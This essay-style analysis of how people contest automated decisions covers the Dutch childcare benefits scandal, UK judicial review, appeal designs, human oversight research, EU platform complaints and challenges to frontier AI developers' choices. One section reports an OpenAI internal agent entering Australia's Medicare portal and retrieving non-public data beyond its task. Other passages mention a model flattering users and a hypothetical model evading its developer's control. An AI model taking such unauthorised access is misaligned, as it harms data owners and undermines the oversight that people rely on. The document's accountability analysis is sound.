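### The Dutch parents whose appeals failed

In the Netherlands, judges contributed to the harm that the tax authority caused when it reclaimed childcare benefits. The authority paid the benefits in advance, and parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A family that had received €15,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €15,000. Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment, and it reversed that position only in October 2019.

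Automation made it harder for parents to find out why the authority suspected them. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Parents didn't know about the model, and some received files with whole pages blacked out. In March 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised in a memo that it had wronged about 300 families and should compensate them. The authority did not follow the advice, and the memo stayed secret until 2020.

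The families' lawyer, two journalists and a few members of parliament made the affair public. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and criticised parliament and the judges as well as ministers. The government resigned the next month. It had promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent, and the state has since recognised around 40,000. Better explanations of the model would have helped parents show discrimination, but they would not have helped a family with a missing receipt, because the repayment rule was harsh and the courts enforced it.

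### Officials who follow a machine's advice

British law requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need before making a decision, which could reveal faults like Houston's before anyone loses a job. This duty comes from a 1976 dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability. The education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace the schools. He lost in court because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he lacked the information he needed to call its plan unreasonable.

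Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty of inquiry to officials who rely on AI recommendations. Besides checking the facts of the case, they should ask whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is, and the more heavily they rely on it, the more they should ask. Sales would extend the duty to a reasonable examination of the risk of bias. Houston's school district would probably have failed this standard, since it dismissed people over scores that it had never verified.

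The duty may be relevant to asylum decisions. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there was no adequate assessment of how two tools affected the quality of decisions or how far they discriminated. If that is right, officials who rely on those tools may not know enough about them to decide lawfully.

However, courts enforce the duty lightly. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, judges held that they would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants stricter review when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test is flexible enough, because a system's reliability becomes essential information when an official relies heavily on it. Craig's view is more convincing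 where somebody's liberty or safety is at stake, because under the existing test an authority that had read the supplier's accuracy figures could probably persuade a judge that it had made enough inquiries.

To help claimants, Sales also suggests that where there are signs of a fault throughout a system, the court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, since the authority has that information and the claimant doesn't. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has chosen automated decisions in the public sector as one of its ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer.

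### What a court can order

A court that finds a decision unlawful has several possible remedies, some of which leave much more to the public body than others. Suppose a council must provide disabled residents with "reasonable" help at home. On a program's recommendation, an official cuts one woman's help from 35 hours a week to 21 without asking whether anyone had tested the program on people with her condition, and she sues.

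| Remedy | What the court orders | Who sets her hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The council must explain the cut | The council, whose cut stands for now |
| Suspension | The council must provide 35 hours until the court has ruled | The court preserves the old hours for a time |
| Remittal | The council must decide again after proper inquiries | The council |
| Annulment | The cut no longer has any effect | The council, if it wants to try another cut |
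| Substitution | The woman gets the number of hours the judge thinks right | The court |

Courts often annul a decision and remit it at the same time, so the woman would get her 35 hours back while the council reconsidered. Suspension matters most to people who can't wait for a ruling. In Eldridge's case, the first court ordered the government to resume paying his benefits until the court ruled.

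The judge would normally not substitute a new decision for the council's. The council broke the law by failing to inquire, but that failure doesn't establish how many hours are reasonable. To choose a number, the judge would need a social worker's assessment and would have to consider other residents, because the extra 14 hours would come out of the same budget. Parliament also gave this choice to the council, which voters can remove. After testing the program and visiting the woman, the council might lawfully decide on 28 hours, or even on 21 again. She may well feel cheated by that result, even though it would be based on evidence about her.

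The case would be different if a regulation guaranteed 35 hours to anyone who can't get out of bed unaided, and the council accepted that she can't. Only one decision would then be lawful, so sending the case back would only delay it. English judges can formally replace a decision only if a court or tribunal made it and no other outcome was legally possible. But they can order a council to perform a clear duty, which here would have the same effect. American judges reviewing disability benefits have a broader power to change a decision without sending it back, although they must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

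In Houston, the judge thought the right remedy for an unfair policy based on secret algorithms was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets protected. The district could then rate teachers in any other lawful way, but overturning a policy leaves that freedom only where there is a practical alternative.

Remedies become harder to design when a program has made thousands of unlawful decisions. Judges have said that "even if chaos should result, still the law must be obeyed", but Sales finds it difficult to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and made the order anyway. He thinks courts may need orders that do justice to the claimant, spare an expensive and generally effective system, and give the authority time to repair it. This is sensible if the authority immediately stops using the faulty part to make new decisions, because otherwise it will wrong more people during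 the repair.

### Using AI to make agencies easier to challenge

Government decisions are hard to challenge partly because they are too long and technical for most people to examine. When the US government recently revised its limit for fine-particle air pollution, it took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses this example to argue that agencies need expertise to govern complicated technologies, but that this expertise makes them harder for courts, Congress and the public to control. Safeguards such as records and consultations then add paperwork that few people can read.

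Caputo thinks AI could help agencies process claims and comments, and help judges and citizens question the record, for example by asking which assumptions a pollution limit depends on. Caputo would pair these uses with three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier for each AI system covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. They would have to follow a public procedure whenever an update effectively changed the rule that a system applies. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on the agency's general expertise.

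The dossier is the easiest of these to support. With it, Houston's teachers would have learned at once that nobody had audited their scores. The rule about updates directly addresses Citron's complaint, but much depends on which updates lawmakers count as rule changes. If correcting a mistake counted as one, Colorado would have had to consult the public before it stopped refusing cancer patients, further delaying a correction that was already slow. Corrections that bring the code back into line with a statute should be exempt.

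Deferring to audits is riskier. An audit that compared Colorado's results with the law would probably have found many of the 900 wrong rules. But Robodebt's software did what officials wanted, so an auditor who checked only whether it calculated averages correctly would have passed it. Audits also measure how a system performs overall, so an agency with a good audit result could more easily dismiss a claimant whose file is wrong. Courts could limit these risks by deferring only on the points the auditors had tested, and never on whether the policy was lawful.

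Finding capable and independent auditors could also be difficult. Caputo writes that the federal government is cutting its expert staff while reporting more than 3,600 uses of AI. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protection that had kept the president from dismissing the heads of some agencies. An auditor whose superiors want a system approved will find it hard to reject it. Judges and citizens who examine the record with AI could also miss whatever the AI leaves out, much as Colorado's caseworkers missed errors on their screens. Caputo accepts that the tools would need monitoring, legal safeguards and testing for each field. They would be most useful for finding the relevant page in a long record for a person to read.

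## How well appeals and human review work

Houston's teachers, the people who received robodebt letters and the Dutch parents could all appeal, but for years appealing did most of them little good. How well a right to appeal works depends on how lawmakers write it, but also on how many people use it and how often reviewers notice mistakes.

### Four models of a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban describe four models, which result from two choices that lawmakers make. One choice concerns procedure. Lawmakers can write a rule that settles the details in advance, such as what notice people get and how soon they must complain and receive a reply. Or they can write a standard, which just says that people may contest a decision and leaves companies, regulators or courts to work out how. Lawmakers also choose whether to fix the substance, meaning the grounds on which a challenge should succeed.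 The four laws that Kaminski and Urban use as cases fit the models roughly like this:

| | The law does not fix the grounds | The law fixes the grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | US copyright takedown | US credit-card disputes |
| General standard | GDPR, Article 22 | EU right to be forgotten |

Under US copyright law, a website can avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes anything a copyright owner complains about. The user can send a counter-notice, and the website then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. This process is quick because nobody at the website has to decide whether the upload was lawful, but it favours whoever complains first. Verfassungsblog (2024) says that owners' software sends large numbers of notices of doubtful accuracy, and argues that websites remove too much as a result. To get a video back,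 a user has to declare under penalty of perjury that its removal was a mistake and risk a lawsuit, and many people would rather lose the video than do that.

Credit-card customers are better off. The Fair Credit Billing Act covers billing errors, including unauthorised charges and goods that never arrived. Under the timetable in Redo's guide for merchants, *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, the customer has 60 days from the first statement showing the error to complain. The card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer doesn't have to contact the shop first, and can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Issuers have a reason to answer on time, because ignoring the procedure can expose them to civil liability (Law360, 2024).

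The right to be forgotten gives clear grounds for removing search results but little procedure for deciding requests. People in the EU can ask a search engine to stop showing results for their name that are inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public's interest in finding them matters more. The search companies designed the request forms and make the first decision. A newspaper whose article disappears from the results may have had no chance to defend it.

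Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify the procedure or the grounds for contesting a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* quotes Kaminski and Urban's description of the right to contest as "barely articulated". The lack of detail sensibly lets a bank and a hospital handle complaints differently, but it also lets companies largely write the procedure for complaints against themselves.

The credit-card model seems the best of the four for individuals, though it would be hard to copy everywhere. Everyone agrees that a shop shouldn't charge for goods it never delivered, but there is no agreed list of errors in choosing whom to interview for a job.

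### Whether people find appeals fair

People might value an appeal because it makes them feel fairly treated even if they lose, but experiments on this have had mixed results. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on social media moderation. No form of appeal made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

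Participants' appeals may explain why. Participants disputed the decision, but they also questioned the purpose of content moderation and the use of automation, and criticized the whole system as inconsistent. A procedure for restoring one post can't address those broader objections.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more favourable result. They asked 267 people to each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a bank customer whose loan application had failed. The loan was for a house or a holiday, the bank did or didn't explain its decision, and an employee did or didn't check cases in which the software was unsure. Kim either had no appeal, could object and send more information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again.

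Explanations made participants rate the bank's information as fairer, and an option to appeal made them rate its procedure as fairer. The option to appeal accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in procedural ratings that the other conditions did not explain, a large effect for this kind of experiment. Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally. The employee's check made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. In a further analysis, participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

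Participants thought Kim had little say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views at −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 when Kim could object to the initial decision.

Participants in the moderation experiment wrote appeals, while those in the loan experiment only read that Kim could appeal. People may value a right to appeal more when they read about it than when they use it, although loans and social media posts differ in other ways too. In another experiment, whether US Facebook users saw a moderation decision as legitimate depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an appeals process works, since reviewers could correct every error and still be unpopular with the people whose appeals they rightly rejected.

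*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users. It found that gaps in the platforms' automated appeals left room for discrimination. If software mistakes a sex educator's post for pornography, an appeal to similar software will probably produce the same mistake.

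### People who check a machine's work

Many laws rely on a person to catch such mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. One reason is automation bias, the excessive trust in a computer's answer that Citron saw among Colorado's caseworkers. People who do overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases.

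Green worries that oversight policies make matters worse by letting an agency justify a faulty system by pointing to the official who supposedly controls it. Before an agency used an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that its form of oversight works, and to let the public review the evidence. This is a good test for any promise of human review, but few organisations could pass it today, because they would have to know how often their reviewers catch errors.

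Automation bias can also affect appeals. Kaminski and Urban warn that people who are overconfident in a machine's decisions may be prejudiced against anyone who challenges those decisions. An official who believes the software is nearly always right will tend to dismiss a complaint as an excuse.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they have information the system lacks, and an appeal can provide it.

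Telling reviewers how a system tends to fail may also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people with no special training decided whether to grant parole, with and without an AI's recommendation. They saw each candidate's name, age, sex, ethnicity and criminal record. In one condition they also saw a chart of how biased the AI was overall, and this made their decisions fairer. The charts used simulated figures, so a real parole board would first need someone to measure the AI's bias. Its members would also have to keep paying attention to the chart after hundreds of cases.

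### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Europe's largest appeals system covers social media posts, accounts and online listings. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, online platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and may not use software alone to decide complaints. Users of these platforms can also go to a certified outside dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

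According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems between 2024 and early 2026. The platforms reversed almost 30 percent of them, or about 50 million. No court system could have handled so many cases, so these complaint systems are valuable to users who want a post restored.

Users challenge only a small share of platforms' decisions. Platforms report billions of decisions a year to a public EU database, though many concern spam or duplicate listings that nobody would defend. Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

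That figure suggests that platforms' own reviews miss many errors. It doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, because people are more likely to persist with a strong case.

*Designing for Contestation* summarises a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who appealed said the platform had mentioned the option without explaining how to use it. The survey probably overstates how often people appeal, since people who answer surveys about moderation tend to care about it more than most.

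### How many errors appeals correct

An invented example shows why the number of people who appeal matters so much. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 100,000 applications and 6,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 5 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal, the agency receives 300 justified appeals. If 60 percent of those succeed, it corrects 180 errors:

6,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 180

That is 3 percent of the errors, and the other 5,820 people get nothing. The agency could improve the result in several ways:

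| Change | Errors corrected | Share of the 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 3% |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 300 | 5% |
| 10 percent of those wrongly refused appeal | 360 | 6% |
| 50 percent of those wrongly refused appeal | 1,800 | 30% |
| The agency traces 2,000 of the errors to one fault and corrects them all | 2,120 | 35% |

Perfect reviewers would add only 120 corrections, because 95 percent of the people with a good case never reach them. Doubling the number of justified appeals would add more, even with the current reviewers. The largest gain in the table comes from looking for the cause of an error, since this also helps people who never appealed. As Landau and colleagues point out, finding such faults through individual challenges can also save money in the long run. But somebody has to look for the pattern, and the agency would correct no extra errors this way if each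 of its 6,000 errors had a different cause.

The agency could also make fewer errors in the first place. If it halved the number of wrong refusals to 3,000 and appeals still corrected 3 percent of them, 2,910 people would go without their benefits instead of 5,820. That is a greater improvement than in any row of the table. But appeals would correct only 90 refusals instead of 180, so an organisation that judged its appeals process by the number of corrections would think the process had got worse.

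Appeals work well only if people can tell whether the agency decided their case wrongly. If 5 percent of the 94,000 people rightly refused appeal as well, reviewers have 5,000 cases to read and still correct only 180 errors. They would do just as well by picking 5,000 refusals at random. Suppose better notices let people see which facts the agency relied on, so that 25 percent of those wrongly refused appeal but only 2 percent of those rightly refused do. Reviewers then read 3,380 cases and correct 900 errors, which is five times as many corrections for about a third less work.

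Organisations often publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this is a poor measure of how many errors go uncorrected. With 5,000 appeals and 180 successes, the agency has a reversal rate of 3.6 percent. If hardly anyone with a weak case appealed and the agency received only 394 appeals, the same 180 successes would give a rate of 46 percent. In both cases, 5,820 errors remain.

Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that follow. The register would be more informative than a reversal rate because it would show whether the agency had fixed the cause of wrong decisions. The agency would still have to check a random sample of refusals to estimate how many errors it had missed.

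Officials could instead review all 100,000 refusals without waiting for appeals. Suppose they spot 30 percent of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 2 percent of the right ones. They would correct 1,800 errors and make 1,880 new ones. A benefits agency might accept this, since wrongly refusing someone in need is usually worse than wrongly paying someone, but an agency that licenses lorry drivers probably would not.

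### The case for leaving decisions to machines

Calculations like the one above support writers who doubt the value of human review. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq rejects the usual arguments for a general right to a decision by a person. Huq argues that people can be less accurate than machines, and that they can also be hard to understand, so a human decision doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Lawmakers also can't easily separate human decisions from machine ones, because people design every machine and choose its data. In Huq's view, the dispute is about when a person should be involved.

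Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer for the effort. The residents had some reason to distrust officials who wanted to skip their houses, but the change left more defective pipes in the ground.

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives 1,000 borrowers a 20 percent risk of default, about 200 of them should default. This right would help everyone assessed with the model, including people who never complain, and would address faults that an individual appeal can't.

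Calibration alone would not be enough, because a model that gave every borrower the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. Even a good model can be badly wrong about a person whose file contains somebody else's record. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official investigated and found the error. Better calibration would not necessarily have helped her, because the information about her was wrong. Huq's right and a right to contest therefore protect people from different errors, and a legal system could provide both.

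In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further and argues that the law should sometimes require automation and forbid people to intervene. Lobel thinks lawmakers hold machines to a standard they never apply to humans, and should instead compare the two on accuracy, access, openness, how easily someone can trace a failure, how fast they improve, and who is liable. Aviation rules already require automation in some cases. For example, aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Lobel supports the veto because a driver who overrode the system might make the road less safe.

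This argument is strong where everybody agrees on the goal and can measure the result, as with an aircraft's altitude. But whether a lodger belongs to a household, or a driver's detour was fraud, depends on facts the software may not have and on the purpose of the rule. The Uber drivers needed a person to listen when the software got a trip wrong, not to second-guess every trip.

A right to contest also requires much less human involvement than the critics of automation Lobel discusses usually want. The machine can make all 100,000 decisions, and a person need review only the ones that somebody challenges. But Lobel's evidence gives a reason to limit what that person may do. A reviewer who disagrees with an accurate model on the same facts will probably make the decision worse, while one who has new proof that a debt was repaid will probably improve it. An organisation could therefore let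 reviewers reverse decisions freely on new or corrected facts, but require stronger reasons when they only weigh the old facts differently. The rule would have to allow challenges to the model itself, or a biased model's decisions would stand.

### Who gets to deal with a person

People with money and influence can often reach a human without any legal right to one. In *Analog Privilege* (2024), Lévesque gives that name to the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and get personal treatment instead. On social media, governments and high-profile users escape the crude automated moderation applied to everyone else. In child welfare, predictive software may flag a poor family for using publicly funded mental health care. A richer family that pays a private therapist for the same condition never appears in the data, so it has no flag to appeal.

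This counts against Lobel's proposal if only some people have to live with the automation. Officials and executives who can bypass a system also have less reason to fix it. This does not mean everyone should get a human decision, because what matters is whether people can choose. Lévesque accepts that some automation is beneficial, such as faster border checks for travellers who choose them.

A formal right to human review would only partly narrow the gap, because people still have to know about it, find the time and make a case. An agency could reach more people by reviewing some refusals without being asked. Automation can also help. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal to have software clear eligible criminal records without an application, so that even people who didn't know the law had changed, or couldn't face another form, would get a clean record.

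## What changes when the decision is an AI developer's

The loan applicant, the Uber drivers and the people who received robodebt letters could each point to something an organisation had done to them. A frontier developer that changes how its model behaves, or starts a training run, usually isn't making a decision about any particular person. Only some of the procedures that suit a refused loan still work for such a choice.

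| Point | A lender's refusal | A frontier developer's choice | Does the older approach carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether one person gets a loan | How a model behaves, or whether to train or release it | Poorly, because many answers may be reasonable |
| People affected | One applicant | Users, non-users and sometimes everyone | Poorly, because nobody stands out as the person to complain |
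| Notice | A letter | Often nothing until launch | Partly, if the developer publishes its plans |
| Reasons and record | Her data, the rule and the software version | Test results, forecasts and internal arguments | Fairly well, if outsiders can see them |
| Standard | The lender's formula and the law | Often only the developer's own policy | Not without a legal limit |
| Forum and remedy | A reviewer, regulator or court can reopen the case | Few bodies can hear a challenge, and undoing the choice may mean taking it over | Partly |

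Record-keeping is the easiest part to transfer. A developer can log which tests it ran, the results and who approved a release, much as the city logged its benefits decisions. The biggest problem is the lack of a standard for judging the decision. The loan applicant could rely on the lender's own formula, but there is no formula for how cautious a model should be about medical questions.

### A lender that uses a general model

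Suppose a bank gives a general-purpose model an applicant's bank statements and asks whether she can afford a loan. The model misclassifies her regular payments to her sister as gambling, and the bank refuses her. This is still an ordinary individual decision. She can ask the bank for its reasons, correct the mistake and go to a regulator if the bank won't reconsider.

The bank may have a weaker record than if it had used its own software. It can store the statements, its instructions to the model and the answer, but it can't run the case again if the developer has since retired that version of the model. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong.

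If the model often misreads payments between relatives, every other bank that uses it has the same problem. This bank can add an instruction or change supplier, but only the developer can retrain the model. The applicant has no contract with the developer. She could try the argument that succeeded against SCHUFA, that the supplier had in effect made the decision. It looks weaker here because SCHUFA scored people from its own files, whereas this bank supplied the facts and asked the question. As a paying customer, the bank is probably better placed than she is to get the model fixed.

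### A small change for millions of people

In another invented example, a developer learns that users dislike constant advice to see a doctor. It retrains its model, and the share of conversations about symptoms that include this advice falls from 30 percent to 28 percent. With 10 million such conversations a week, 200,000 fewer people get the advice. If one in 10,000 of them has a serious illness that a doctor would have caught, the change harms 20 people a week, or about 1,000 a year.

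The model left out the advice in 70 percent of conversations before the change and leaves it out in 72 percent now. For a sick person who got no advice, the chance that the change was responsible is therefore 2 in 72, or less than 3 percent. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,000 people would lose their cases.

The developer also has a respectable defence. Each week, the other 199,980 people avoided a needless warning and perhaps a needless appointment. Whether that is worth 20 missed illnesses depends on how one values each outcome and how busy doctors are. A reviewer looking for an error, as the city's reviewer did, would not find one.

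When nobody can explain every output, Abiri suggests that the company instead publish stable principles on what the model is meant to do and will not do, and offer a predictable way to ask for a second look. Here the developer could publish its policy on medical advice, announce the change, and let doctors and patient groups argue against it. This would replace the individual letter fairly well. But Abiri doubts that good procedure can justify a company's power. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, can make moderation less arbitrary, but that does not show why Meta should govern so much public speech.

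Changes to a model's behaviour are at least easy to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days.

### A training run that has harmed nobody yet

Suppose a developer plans a training run that might produce a model able to help design a pathogen or to evade its developer's control. Everyone alive is at risk, but outsiders may not know about the run. The record consists of forecasts, results from smaller models and, later, tests of partly trained versions, because there is no finished model to test. Honest experts might put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred.

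Most legal remedies come after the harm. They can still help the refused borrower, because the bank can lend her the money next month. But compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe, and a court can't reopen the decision once its consequences have spread around the world. A useful challenge would have to come before or during the run, when the evidence is weakest.

### The Medicare breach

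In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

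OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

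Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to enter the portal. Outsiders could challenge the company's earlier and later choices, such as letting an agent with fewer safeguards reach government websites, discovering the breach only in a later review, and then waiting at least four weeks to report it. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

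This case should have been easier to contest than the training run, because it had one identifiable victim with a government's resources. But the victim could do nothing until OpenAI told it about the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), criticises both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also puts some blame on the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents were not designed to identify and respond to anything so unusual. It recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. That is sensible, although a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first eight weeks.

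The government also lacked a clear standard, as it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review's recommendations include a possible offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors could then rely on what the company did, without showing that anyone intended the agent to break in.

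An Australian inquiry provided a forum for questioning OpenAI, which admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). An inquiry can demand reasons but can't penalise anyone. In November, the government announced that it would create a regulator able to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, so Australia has had a warning with fairly little direct harm.

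### Letting groups challenge a company's choices

Perhaps groups can usefully challenge a general choice even if no individual can. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue for public contestability, where groups outside a company can challenge its general choices and get a response. They start from AI companies' promises to serve the public interest. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and their views change as they discover what a model does, so a company can't settle the question once and for all.

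Some AI companies have consulted the public about their decisions. Anthropic, for example, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor see two problems with these consultations. A majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a minority. The company also still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so it can leave out the subjects most damaging to its interests. If outsiders had a right to object, they could raise the subjects the company left out.

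Their first condition is the capacity to organise. Existing complaint systems mostly deal with people one at a time, and campaign groups often get a company's attention only through a personal contact or a scandal. Cohen and Suzor want formal routes that any group that meets objective criteria could use without an invitation. One proposal is a data cooperative, which would negotiate with developers over the use of its members' data. In the medical example, a patients' association could collect cases and notice a rise in late diagnoses that no single patient could connect to the model.

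Groups that organise well do not always represent the people affected. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online consultations in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected citizens exploited the rules and the same participants tended to dominate. They reply that people will coordinate anyway, and that hidden coordination does more harm. That is a good reason to register groups openly, but registration doesn't help people who have no group.

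The second condition is a separation of powers, so that several partly independent people or bodies can check a decision. These might include staff, directors, auditors, customers and suppliers. A government that buys AI services could write public commitments into the contract and let outside groups enforce them. Cohen and Suzor also point out that Apple, Amazon and Google dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That case shows how much pressure suppliers can apply, but it is an awkward model because people who disagreed with the companies had few ways to challenge them.

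The third condition is that the company is not the only source of information. Cohen and Suzor propose public databases where anyone can report incidents, and a right to request documents from companies, like freedom of information laws for governments. They warn that companies under-report incidents when reporting requirements are unclear. A public database would probably have exposed the change in medical advice sooner than the Medicare breach, which the government apparently had not noticed.

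### Limits that a court can enforce

These conditions determine who can challenge a company and what they know, but not when they should win. Cohen and Suzor concede that courts can intervene only if there are "justiciable limits" on the use of AI, meaning limits that a court can apply. Making it easier to sue will therefore achieve little by itself. If no law limits how risky a training run may be, a judge has no standard to apply to it, however many people can sue. Cohen and Suzor conclude that groups also need a say in setting the limits.

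Standing, the legal right to bring a challenge, is a separate obstacle. As Cohen and Suzor note, some legal systems require a concrete injury, which blocks suits to prevent hypothetical harm. Others require separate proof of each person's loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent, because the claimant had not tried to prove what had happened to each user. The suggested award was £750 a person, too little for most people to sue over alone.

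In US federal courts, claimants must show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of false entry in their files, but the Court denied them damages because they had faced only a risk of harm.

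A risk of harm can be enough to bring a case when claimants ask a court to prevent the harm rather than award compensation for it. In 2006 an appeal court in Washington heard an environmental group's case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The pesticide raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by only about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would be expected to develop it. The group then lost on other grounds. A training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would pose a risk 20 times as large to each member.

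Proving the risk is therefore harder than showing that it is large enough. Scientists could estimate the cancer risk from measurements of ozone and decades of medical data, but a judge would want to know where the 1 in 10,000 came from, and no accepted method exists for producing such a number. Judges are also wary of harm that depends on what other people might do. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls, because several uncertain decisions by officials and judges would have had to come first. Harm from a pathogen that a criminal made with a model's help would also depend on a series of uncertain decisions.

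People can sometimes sue over a danger that everyone shares. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change because rising seas threatened its own coastline. Lawmakers can also make standing easier to establish by giving people a right to a proper procedure. The Court has said that someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can object to a missing environmental assessment without proving that the assessment would have stopped the dam. But a training run has no obvious group of people who, like the dam's neighbours, are more exposed to the danger than everyone else.

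### Environmental review as a precedent

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US federal agencies must study major projects before they carry out, fund or permit them. If a project is likely to affect the environment significantly, the agency publishes a draft statement of the project's effects and the alternatives to it, invites comments and responds to them. People with standing can then sue if they think the study is inadequate. A training run would need this kind of early challenge.

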